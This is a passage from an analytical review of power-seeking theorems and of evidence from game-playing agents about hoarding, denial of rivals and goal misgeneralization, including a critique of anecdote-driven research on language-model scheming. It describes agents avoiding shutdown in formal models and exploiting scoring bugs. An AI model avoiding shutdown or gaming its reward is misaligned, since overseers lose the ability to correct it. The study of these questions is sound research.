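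Whether a learning algorithm is retargetable depends partly on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure from a series of dangerous rooms. The early Atari agent DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of treasure values would make it leave. A better explorer might stay for the key in the first room because the key is worth more than a sword three rooms away. Swapping the two values would send it to the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to seek power.

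Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how a trained agent behaves in situations unlike any in its training. Many goals may fit everything the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent might learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

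In their model, the agent reaches a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. The proof has three steps:

1. Training did not involve any of the states that the agent can now reach, so reassigning the rewards among those states leaves a goal that still fits the training.
2. Suppose shutting down is best under one such goal. The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it could collect the reward of some other states again and again. Shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any state that the agent could revisit often enough.
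3. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states makes carrying on the better choice.

If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. This is again three quarters when n = 3.

The discount factor determines how many states count. To count, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely must have a discounted number of visits above 1. At γ = 0.99, this includes any such state the agent can reach within 459 steps, but at γ = 0.9 the limit is 22 steps.

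The result depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, and all goals that fit its training must be equally likely. The world must have finitely many states and actions, rewards must not be negative, and the discount factor γ must be high. The agent must also be unable to return to any state it saw in training.

The assumption that all goals are equally likely is the hardest to defend, because a learning algorithm may strongly favour some goals over others that fit the training just as well. The assumption that rewards are never negative also excludes games that penalise every step.

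### One player's power and another's

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extended the definition to games with several players. A player's power is the most it could expect to score, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept their present strategies. If the players' scores always add up to the same constant, their powers add up to at least that constant, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

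Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes that a perfect opponent would punish. As one improves, the other loses opportunities to win.

Applying the definition to hide-and-seek gives a less obvious result. Take the earlier example in which a seeker climbs into the fort after 60 steps, so the hiders finish with −24 points and the seekers with 24. Assume that this is the seekers' best response to an unlocked ramp, and that they cannot surf on boxes:

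| Hiders' strategy | Hiders' power | Seekers' power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a fort and leave the ramp | 144 | 24 | 168 |
| Build a fort and lock the ramp away | 144 | −144 | 0 |

Locking the ramp raises the hiders' score, but by this definition their power stays the same, since they could have locked it all along. It lowers the seekers' power by 168 points.

The theorem applies to hide-and-seek because the game's rewards are zero-sum. It does not cover Gathering, where each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to Stavrianos and Turner's work, reports a partial result that power is not scarce in the same sense when all players share one payoff. It proposes that, more generally, scarcity depends on how well the players' goals align.

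Tarsney similarly leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In one of his examples, a group is ordering a pizza and each person would accept any topping someone else suggested. Each person then has complete power over the order, and no one has to lose power for another to have it.

### Why the game cases do not test the theorems

The theorems describe what to expect when an agent's goal is unknown, but a game agent's reward is written in its training code. In the 20-turn worker game, we can calculate that a player who wants the largest army should stop buying workers after turn 15 or 16. Whether most other rewards would also favour buying workers doesn't change the best strategy for an agent trained to win.

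A single game can't refute a claim about most goals. The Road Runner agent that died to repeat Level 1 earned more reward by dying, and the theorems allow for such reward functions. AlphaStar's large economy is equally weak evidence for the theorems. The game cases illustrate how an outcome reward can make resources or survival useful. But designers tend to build games in which players need minerals to build armies and stop scoring when they die, so these cases are not a random sample of goals or worlds.

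Most games also treat endings differently from Turner and colleagues' model, in which "game over" is a state like any other and the agent keeps collecting that state's reward. Adding the same amount to every state's reward therefore doesn't change the best choice in that model. In ordinary game software, an agent earns nothing after termination, so subtracting enough from every step's reward makes dying immediately the best choice.

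Researchers could test the theorems on game agents by replacing the reward in the hide-and-seek arena with hundreds of randomly drawn ones, training agents on each, and counting how many lock the ramps away. But the result would depend on what the random rewards were given for. For example, a player at the start of Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. Most random rewards favour climbing down if they are given for what happens later in the game, but four fifths favour a fatal action if they are given for the first action itself.

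### How much the theorems establish

Thorstad argued in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that these proofs provide little support for fears of catastrophe. Tarsney's 2025 paper is partly a reply. He accepts that the earlier theorems rely on specific assumptions about rewards and environments, and tries to defend a more general claim.

Tarsney considers agents that choose among probabilities of different outcomes. In the simplest case, one position offers every possibility that another does and more, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose that position than the other. If it extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get there.

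Real choices usually involve trade-offs that make such comparisons impossible. In the worker game, 4 units buy one worker or four soldiers, and neither purchase leaves open everything that the other does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, they look like this:

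| | Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome and is content with the rest | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are the chances of an acceptable result. The first agent gets more from ruling out an outcome and the second from promoting one, so we can't tell which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agents' goals. Tarsney finds an important exception, which is that an agent able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have little reason to prefer any other position. His results are therefore more predictive when near-absolute power is within reach.

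Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that fears of catastrophe depend on the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. This is much stronger than the claim that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue it. Thorstad compares power to money, which helps him achieve many of his goals but does not make him willing to rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. A game agent rewarded only for winning has no such competing concerns unless its designers add them, so its behaviour is a poor guide to agents that have them.

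Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent does things such as counting sheep. In the hub example, if A became four separate end states with independent rewards, four sevenths of goals would favour A's exit over the hub. If agents chose this way, designers could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict its choices.

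A defender of the theorems could assume that the agent cares about differences among the outcomes open to it if it survives, but not about differences among sheep-counting states. That is plausible, but the theorems were meant to work without assumptions about what the agent cares about.

Thorstad also argues that reassigning an agent's rewards reveals little about how it will behave, because the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, a decent person is no more likely to do something terrible just because there are many terrible things they could do. Krakovna and Kramar partly address this objection by considering only goals that fit the agent's training. But they still treat those goals as equally likely, while Thorstad expects capable agents with reasonably good training to learn some values much more readily than others. Turner has since moved in a similar direction. In a note added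 to the multi-player work, he says it is a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, because reward shapes what an agent learns but isn't necessarily what the agent pursues.

Thorstad concludes that the strong claim lacks support, but it could still be true. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe either, but he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

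## Do game agents hoard and deny only because the rules reward it?

Thorstad's criticism concerns arguments about agents in general, but writers on AI risk also cite game agents as evidence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe tool use in hide-and-seek as an instrumental goal that made the agents more powerful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same experiment to illustrate power-seeking, and stresses that the agents earned points only for hiding or finding each other. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the experiment as an early case of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful.

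A sceptic can object that the games themselves explain all this. The objection has three steps:

1. The rules make resources, and often a rival's losses, count towards winning.
2. An agent that gathers and denies under such rules has only learned the game.
3. Its behaviour therefore says nothing about agents outside such games.

The rules can "reward" gathering in two senses. A designer may reward the agent directly for every unit of a resource, in which case its collecting is no evidence that agents gather things for their instrumental value. Or the resource may only help the agent get something else that the designer rewards. We need to separate these cases before we can judge the objection.

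### What the designers paid for

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, was rewarded directly for both gathering and denial. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the reward for each event. A hero received 5 for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.15 for a "deny", which means finishing off one of your own side's soldiers so that the enemy gets no gold for the kill.

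A deny was therefore worth as much as 25 gold, and gathering about 830 gold at the start of the game earned a hero as much reward as winning. The designers scaled these rewards down as the game went on, so that after 20 minutes it took about 2,300 gold to match a win. They deducted 0.6 for killing an enemy hero because the gold and experience from the kill already earned a large reward.

OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If one enemy gained 100 gold, worth 0.6 in reward, each of the five heroes on the other side lost 0.12. Anyone reading these figures would expect OpenAI Five to gather gold and keep it from its opponents.

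*Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes another strategy game, a small one built for research, with even larger rewards for gathering. Agents earned 10 for winning, 1 for each resource they harvested and 1 for each worker they produced, so producing ten workers earned as much as a victory. The paper acknowledges that an agent could earn more from these smaller rewards than from winning.

OpenAI also ran a small experiment in which Dota agents were rewarded only for the result of the game. They still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, reaching a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for that opponent and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. These agents probably learned to gather gold as a means to winning, because heroes need equipment to win and a script bought it with their gold. Their rating doesn't measure how much they gathered, though. They also learned more slowly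 and played the beginning of the game less well, which is when players mostly collect gold and experience. Rewards for collecting these may explain much of OpenAI Five's early gathering.

AlphaStar's worker production is harder to attribute to its reward because its training began with human games. People who play StarCraft II build workers constantly, so a network that copied them would do the same whether or not this increased its reward. Only the workers AlphaStar built beyond the number human players usually build could be evidence of the reward's effect.

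The table sorts the main cases by what earned reward:

| Behaviour | Did the thing itself earn reward? | Did a rival's loss earn reward? | Did training use human games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five gathers gold | yes | yes | only to vary item purchases |
| AlphaStar builds workers | no | only through the result | yes |
| Hiders take boxes and lock ramps away | no | yes | no |
| Hiders trap seekers away from food | no | yes | no |
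| Envious agents destroy a neighbour's apples | no | yes, by reducing the penalty for trailing | no |
| Gathering agents remove rivals | no | no | no |
| An armed agent guards a territory in the commons game | no | no | no |

Gathering is a better example of opponent denial as a means to an end than hide-and-seek, which writers on AI risk usually cite, because agents in Gathering earned no reward for a rival's loss.

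### Why "it only helped them win" is not a refutation

Researchers did not reward hiders for locking a ramp or Gathering agents for hitting a rival. Baker and colleagues contrast their hide-and-seek experiment with earlier research on tool use, in which designers explicitly rewarded agents for using tools.

Carlsmith explains the result by saying that the boxes and ramps were resources, in the sense that what the agents did with them could greatly affect their reward. He adds that competition also gives an agent a reason to control things that only its opponent could use, which is why hiders dealt with ramps.

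The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour. Even if the hiders locked the ramps only because it helped them win, as a sceptic might say, their behaviour is an instance of the thesis.

It is only one instance, however. Thorstad divides Bostrom's statement of the thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" says that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" says that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. The game cases are relevant to the inference from usefulness to pursuit because they show that training can turn a useful act into a habit. They provide little evidence about a wide range of goals, since each agent was trained on one reward in one kind of world.

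### What the designers put into the games

The sceptic can answer that designers decided what would be useful. In Gathering, the beam was the only action that directly affected another agent, and its only effect was to help remove that agent. Agents could not give a rival apples or repair anything for it, so the most they could do to help was to leave it alone and not take all the apples.

The designers of hide-and-seek similarly chose to include locks that the other team could not undo. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that they were not trying to discourage resource-seeking and seem to have set up the game to test whether tool use would emerge.

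Most of the famous cases also come from contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When Leibo and colleagues rewarded agents for hunting close together in Wolfpack, the same learning method produced agents that waited for their partner, so someone who had seen only that game might conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents cooperative.

The designers did not choose everything, though. If the rules had simply dictated the strategies, the designers should have been able to predict them, but Baker and colleagues failed to predict several. They originally thought locking the ramps would be the last strategy to appear, and were surprised when seekers began surfing on boxes and hiders responded by locking every box. They also did not foresee that hiders would protect food by trapping the seekers in a corner.

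The researchers' surprise is limited evidence. They failed to predict which objects the hiders would lock and when, but anyone could have guessed that hiders with locks and a head start would find some way to obstruct the seekers, because the contest's design encouraged it.

These games cannot show how common hoarding or denial would be elsewhere. To estimate that, researchers would need to sample environments without selecting for conflict, and give agents ways to help each other that are as easy to learn as ways to do harm.

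### What happened when the rules changed

If the sceptic is right that agents gather and deny only because the rules reward it, they should stop when the rules change so that it no longer benefits them. If they instead have a strong general drive to acquire or deny, some of this behaviour should persist.

The results mostly fit the sceptic's prediction. Agents in the game Gathering left rivals alone when apples were plentiful enough, and hiders ignored food that needed a longer fence. Agents destroyed apples they could not collect, but only when they were penalised for trailing.

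Carlsmith describes the same sensitivity to effort in people. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but most don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return. He concludes that power-seeking depends on an agent's abilities, objectives and circumstances. The hiders faced a similar choice about food, because protecting it took more work while the reward per pellet stayed the same.

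These experiments support the sceptic's view that the agents have no drive to hoard or deny. They also support the reply to the sceptic, because agents learned to deny rivals when it was useful and they were able to do it, even without a direct reward for hitting a rival.

In each of these comparisons, the researchers trained agents separately under each set of rules. The results show that training responds to what the rules reward, but not that an agent already trained under scarcity would stop firing if moved to a map full of apples. The evidence against a drive to hoard or deny is therefore weaker for trained agents than for the training process.

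The hiders that ignored food are also ambiguous evidence, because they may have failed to find a profitable strategy. If so, we can't infer from their behavior whether they would guard the food once they learned how.

### Striking cases without a count

Much of what people know about these behaviours comes from collected anecdotes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) compiles a database of examples that draws heavily on existing lists. One of those lists contained more than 70 cases of specification gaming, the broader category that includes the circling boat.

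We can't work out how often agents exploit their games from the 70 collected cases, because nobody knows how many agents had the chance to. Seventy cases would be 7% of 1,000 such agents but only 0.07% of 100,000. The collectors meant their lists to show what can happen, so they didn't record the agents that finished the race or left a spare tool where it was.

People also repeat results selectively within a single project. Only one of the three Q\*bert training runs found the scoring bug, but that is the one people describe.

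The same problem affects stories of restraint. AlphaGo's half-point win became famous because its opponent was a champion and the margin was tiny. An agent that won by an ordinary margin, with an ordinary number of pieces left, would have given neither side a good story.

Systematic comparisons are more informative than lists of examples because they include the versions where nothing striking happened. Baker and colleagues varied the arena in seven ways, and agents reached ramp defence in four of them. This doesn't mean that denial generally appears four times in seven, because the researchers chose those versions to study the effects of variety. Leibo and colleagues reported beam use across a range of apple supplies and removal times, including those where agents were peaceful.

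To estimate fairly how often agents hoard or deny, researchers would need to choose a set of games before anyone had seen the results. For each game, they would write down what an agent could take or withhold, and what would count as more than it needed. They would then report every training run, including those in which agents neither hoarded nor denied. The resulting rate would apply only to those games.

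### What happened in ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes what can go wrong when researchers rely on striking examples to study whether language models "scheme", meaning that the models covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

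The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers had not worked out how often two signs would fit a scene by chance, and they tended to write down the most impressive combinations, which weakens the enthusiasts' view that she had made up a new phrase for a new animal.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded Nim's sessions with trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by responding to his trainer's breathing. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. The evidence fitted a more mundane explanation, that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

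Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that implies beliefs and desires. Descriptions of game agents can be criticized for such language too. Leibo and colleagues, for example, use "greed" for how much more an agent scores by attacking a peaceful rival than under mutual peace, and "fear" for how much more it scores by fighting back against an aggressive rival than by staying peaceful. Both are standard terms in the study of such games, but a casual reader could easily take them for descriptions of the agents' feelings.

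One way to remove this influence is to change the story but keep the structure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a test in which a model receives conflicting instructions about shutting down could be repeated with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. Gathering can be retold in the same way. The agent sees apples as green squares, its rival as a red square and itself as a blue one. It learns that aiming a certain action at the red square twice makes that square disappear for a while, leaving more green squares to collect. The results are the same, but few people would describe the agent in this version as hostile.

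Leibo and colleagues used a learning method from a family that some researchers consider a leading theory of how animals form habits. They therefore said that their model covered only the part of cooperation that arises by habit, and left out conscious deliberation.

One well-documented experiment is enough to show that an outcome reward can lead an agent to take away its opponent's tools. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to possible risks, but they argue that only repetition can reveal a tendency. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, which might be a mistake if it happens once and suggests cheating only if it happens repeatedly.

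The comparison with apes fits game agents less well in other respects. Researchers can run a game agent through thousands of episodes, change one rule and measure its behaviour again, as they did in the studies of Gathering. Summerfield and colleagues also admit that the abilities of AI systems are growing quickly, unlike those of chimpanzees.

The claim that Nim had learned a language lost its support when it turned out that he could have been signing for food by trial and error. Game agents, by contrast, are already known to learn by trial and error, because they are trained that way. This undermines any claim that the hiders wanted power, but not the claim that rewarding them for staying hidden led them to lock up the ramps.

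### How far the objection succeeds

OpenAI Five and the Gym-μRTS agents received rewards for gold, resources or workers, which is enough to explain why they gathered them. AlphaStar is weaker evidence that agents hoard without such rewards, because we don't know how much of its worker production came from imitating human players.

The objection holds for the other agents in the table, whose behaviour does not show that they have a drive. The payoffs are enough to explain why hiders locked ramps and Gathering agents removed rivals, and the behaviour generally did not develop where the payoffs were missing. Hadshar makes a related point about agents that seem to have learned the wrong goal. An observer sees only their behaviour, which several goals or a simple rule of thumb might produce. Some of the agents in the table might have a drive, but the published cases give no reason to think so.

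Game results can be evidence about agents in other environments even if the agents learned only the game. They learned to use whatever the environment offered as a means to reward, including things that earned no reward in themselves. If money, computing power or access is useful in the same way in another environment, and agents explore enough during training to discover this, there is reason to expect them to acquire it there too. Game results can support this prediction, but they can't show how often its conditions hold.

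Even that prediction needs a qualification, because the game designers rarely tried to prevent acquisition or denial. Hiders were not penalized for locking every box, and Gathering agents were not penalized for firing. Carlsmith suggests that developers of more capable systems would probably train against any power-seeking they could see, and that this training might also discourage plans that involve power-seeking. The reputation experiment with apple-gathering agents is a small example, because adding a reward for a good reputation reduced the time agents spent out of play.

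Rejecting the game cases as evidence of a drive also weakens the wider argument about power-seeking less than their fame suggests. In 2023, Hadshar judged the empirical evidence for power-seeking to be weak, with demonstrations only in toy environments, and the conceptual arguments to be much stronger. She interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, and several told her that experiments contributed little to their concern. One guessed that about 60% of their concern came from theoretical arguments and 40% from empirical examples.

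## Do acquisitive habits carry over to new tasks in generated worlds?

Most comparisons so far don't show whether an agent keeps gathering or denying after the behaviour stops being useful, because researchers trained new agents under each set of rules. To find out, they have to train an agent in one kind of world and test it in another without letting it learn more. The closest tests use small worlds that a program generates anew for each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a layout.

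### Keys with nothing to open

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses up one key to open each chest. The agent earned reward for every chest it opened and nothing for keys, so the keys had only instrumental value. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half their keys were useless.

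In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it headed for the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them and left the remaining chests closed.

This meets the definition of resource hoarding, and the surplus is unusually easy to define because the task needs exactly one key per chest. But Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent picked up. They describe its behavior and plot its average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. They also didn't compare it with an agent trained where keys were plentiful. Some of the drop in reward might have occurred because fewer chests are harder to find.

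A simpler possibility is that the agent learned to approach keys rather than to hoard them. During training, every key was worth having and chests were never far away, so an agent could have scored well by heading for the nearest key and opening chests as it came across them. Langosco and colleagues similarly describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn because an agent gets keys more often than rewards.

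The mistake with the pictures supports this simpler explanation. An agent that approached anything resembling a key would chase even keys it already had, although doing so would not help it build up a stock.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a similar test with better comparisons. Their agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earned 1 point for an apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The agent could carry up to ten shields but earned nothing for picking them up.

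The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting them and got fewer apples as a result.

Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they were only walking into the shields by accident. Training differed only in episode length, so this is good evidence that the first agent kept collecting shields because it had rarely been in a world without monsters.

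The agent trained on short episodes pursued shields less single-mindedly than it could have. Shah and colleagues place its behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters.

In another of their experiments, an agent never stopped learning and its world never restarted. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped so clumsily that there were usually ten trees. As it improved, it felled nearly all of them and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent wiped them out and could not recover.

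Chopping trees was directly rewarded, so this experiment is not evidence about instrumental value, but it shows an agent carrying a habit from a time when trees were plentiful into a shortage it had caused. In the commons game described earlier, an agent training alone learned to harvest apples with restraint, but it got a fresh supply at the start of every episode, so its early mistakes did no lasting harm.

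### How much experience of surplus an agent needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to find out how often an agent must encounter surplus keys before it stops collecting them. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. In either kind of maze, an agent could open at most three chests and had 128 steps to do so. It could see the whole maze and the keys it was carrying, so it had the information to work out when it had enough keys.

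With ordinary training, agents did poorly in mazes with surplus keys unless at least about 10% of their training mazes were of this kind. They did well in mazes where keys were scarce, so the poor results were not due to a general failure to learn the game.

The researchers also recorded how many keys the agents carried on average. The agents that did worst in mazes with surplus keys carried the most, as one would expect if they were collecting too many. The measure is imperfect, because an agent that has trouble finding chests will also carry more keys. Carrying more than three is a clearer sign of collecting too many, since there are only three chests to open.

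A made-up example shows why a few mazes with surplus keys make so little difference. Suppose an agent could open the three chests on steps 20, 40 and 60. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, it would earn 2.89 points. If the agent first spends 60 steps collecting the other seven keys, it opens the chests on steps 80, 100 and 120 and earns 2.72 points, only 6% less. If collecting those keys takes 100 steps, it has time to open just one chest and earns 69% less.

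Even this larger loss has little effect on the agent's average score if such mazes are rare. If they make up 1% of training, over-collecting lowers the average by about 0.7%, and training may never correct it. At 10%, the loss is about 7%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the levels that would expose a wrong goal are rare enough, an agent can pursue that goal everywhere and still come very close to the best possible average score. The proof shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how likely that is.

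The share of training levels that must be changed also varies between games. In CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, agents learned to run to the end of the level, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained some agents only in mazes with surplus keys. These agents did worse than the others where keys were scarce. Their scores don't show whether they collected too few keys, but they do suggest that agents kept whatever way of playing suited their training, whether or not it was acquisitive.

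The researchers then tried a program that looked for mazes with high "regret", meaning that the agent scored far below the best possible score, and used them more often in training. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret in mazes with many of them, so it gets more practice there.

The strongest version of this method also made altered copies of the mazes it had chosen. When it calculated the best possible score exactly, by checking 21,600 orders in which to collect keys and open chests, it largely prevented the problem, even if only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. It did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best score from the agent's own best attempts. Agents seldom scored well by luck in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much they could improve there.

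### What hide-and-seek agents took to new tasks

Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five new single-agent tasks, against agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained on the novelty reward described earlier.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of training in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | slightly worse than training on novelty |
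| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

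The result for shelter construction is the most surprising, because the agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters for themselves. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to easily separate out the useful parts. They suggest the agents did better on three tasks by reusing what they had learned about recognising objects and places, whereas the other two would have required them to reuse whole skills.

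The researchers also tested agents taken from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. On the lock-and-return task, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, later agents had no consistent advantage, and agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps, did about as well as the rest.

These tests measured skill, not acquisitiveness. A score for building a shelter doesn't show whether the agent also locked boxes it had no use for. The blueprint task would have been a good task for checking this, because it had eight boxes and at most four sites, so at least four boxes were always spare.

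The method would also have made such a habit hard to detect. Before training the agents on each new task, the researchers reset the network's last layer, which turns its computations into actions. An agent that had been locking every box it saw would probably have stopped after the reset, whether or not the new task gave it a reason to. In the object counting task, the agent could not act at all, and the researchers trained only a new part of the network to give the answers.

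Baker and colleagues tested unaltered agents in larger games of hide-and-seek. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two. It fell even more slowly when there were more boxes than in training.

The hiders evidently coped with more objects than they were used to, but the extra ramps were as dangerous as the original two. Locking them still made sense, so the test can't distinguish a habit of locking ramps from a response to the threat from the seekers. The researchers also reported the hiders' reward but not the number of ramps they locked.

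### Held-out games in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which generates both three-dimensional worlds and the games that agents play in them. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as being near a yellow sphere or holding a purple one, and an agent earns 1 point for every step on which the conditions hold. The agent receives its goal as an input, so unlike the maze agents, it doesn't have to infer its goal from past reward.

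The researchers tested their agent on 11,746 held-out tasks, each a combination of a world, a game and other players. After five rounds of training, the agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve. It could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had not trained on.

One of their tests comes close to testing whether old habits persist. They gave the agent a goal for the first third of a long episode and then replaced it with another. The agent did almost exactly as well at the new goal as it did when they also erased its memory at the switch. If it had kept pursuing the old goal, it should have done worse. However, the goals were simple and the other player stood still, so the agent had no rival to exclude.

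The agent acted in ways that look like denial. It had a device that could remove a player or an object for 3 seconds, and it tended to use this on players holding an object relevant to its own goal, regardless of what those players intended to do with the object. In a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, it took a yellow sphere from an opponent and kept it, which gave the agent a sphere and stopped the opponent from countering the agent.

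Stooke and colleagues describe these acts but don't say how often they occurred. The agent couldn't see other players' goals, so removing anyone who held a useful object might have been a reasonable precaution. To test whether it was a habit, researchers could give the agent a goal that doesn't depend on whether the other player holds the object, and see whether it removes the player just as often.

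They did measure conflict and cooperation, using 13 versions of the agent saved at different points in its last round of training. Every version played every other in 1,000 different worlds. In one game, an agent could use either of two spheres, only one of which the other player wanted. The more training the agents had, the more often they avoided a conflict by choosing the sphere the other player did not want, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward.

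This is evidence that restraint can carry over to a new game, even one where it has no clear payoff, though the restraint depended on the opponent. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, agents became more cooperative over training when they played copies of themselves, but they were more likely to dominate when they played versions from very early in training. None of these versions had trained against each other.

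XLand agents made a mistake similar to that of the key-collecting agents. When the researchers put a chasm between an agent and its goal, the agent fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no inescapable places, just as Langosco and colleagues' training mazes rarely gave an agent reason to leave a key behind.

These probe games tested how agents treated other players, not whether they gathered more than they needed. XLand's successor would suit that question better. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents AdA, an agent with memory, which DeepMind trained to adapt to a new task within a few attempts. Such an agent could discover during the test that a resource is useless and stop collecting it. The network that Langosco and colleagues used had no memory, so it could not learn from earlier events in the same maze.

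### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

The Melting Pot scores given earlier were for agents playing with familiar partners, but the suite is mainly meant to test them with unfamiliar ones. Leibo and colleagues created more than 80 test scenarios, including some about sharing resources, and trained many of the unfamiliar partners with reinforcement learning. They found weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not revealed.

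Pairing an agent with new partners is a useful test of whether denial persists. An agent that learned to remove rivals because they ate too many apples might later meet partners that take only a few. If it kept attacking at the same rate, its aggression would no longer depend on how much a rival took.

An agent's score in such a test is not enough to show that its habits have carried over, because it might earn 50 apples by sharing a patch or by driving everyone else away. Researchers would need to record how often it fires and at whom, as they did in the original studies of Gathering. Melting Pot's scenarios change the partners but keep the apples valuable, so they are better suited to testing for denial than for hoarding.

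### The missing experiment

Several of these studies contain parts of a direct test for an acquisitive habit:

| Study | Value of the resource at test | What the researchers measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, keys | half the keys were surplus | reward | none |
| Shah and colleagues, shields | useless once the monsters were gone | shields and apples collected | agents trained on longer episodes, and random play |
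| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, keys | 7 of 10 keys were surplus | reward and keys carried | agents trained with more surplus keys |
| Baker and colleagues, extra ramps | still useful to lock | reward | smaller numbers of ramps |

None of the four includes agents for which the resource was never useful, so it is hard to tell how much collecting comes from having once needed it. Some agents might pick up keys because the keys are in the way, or because nothing discourages it.

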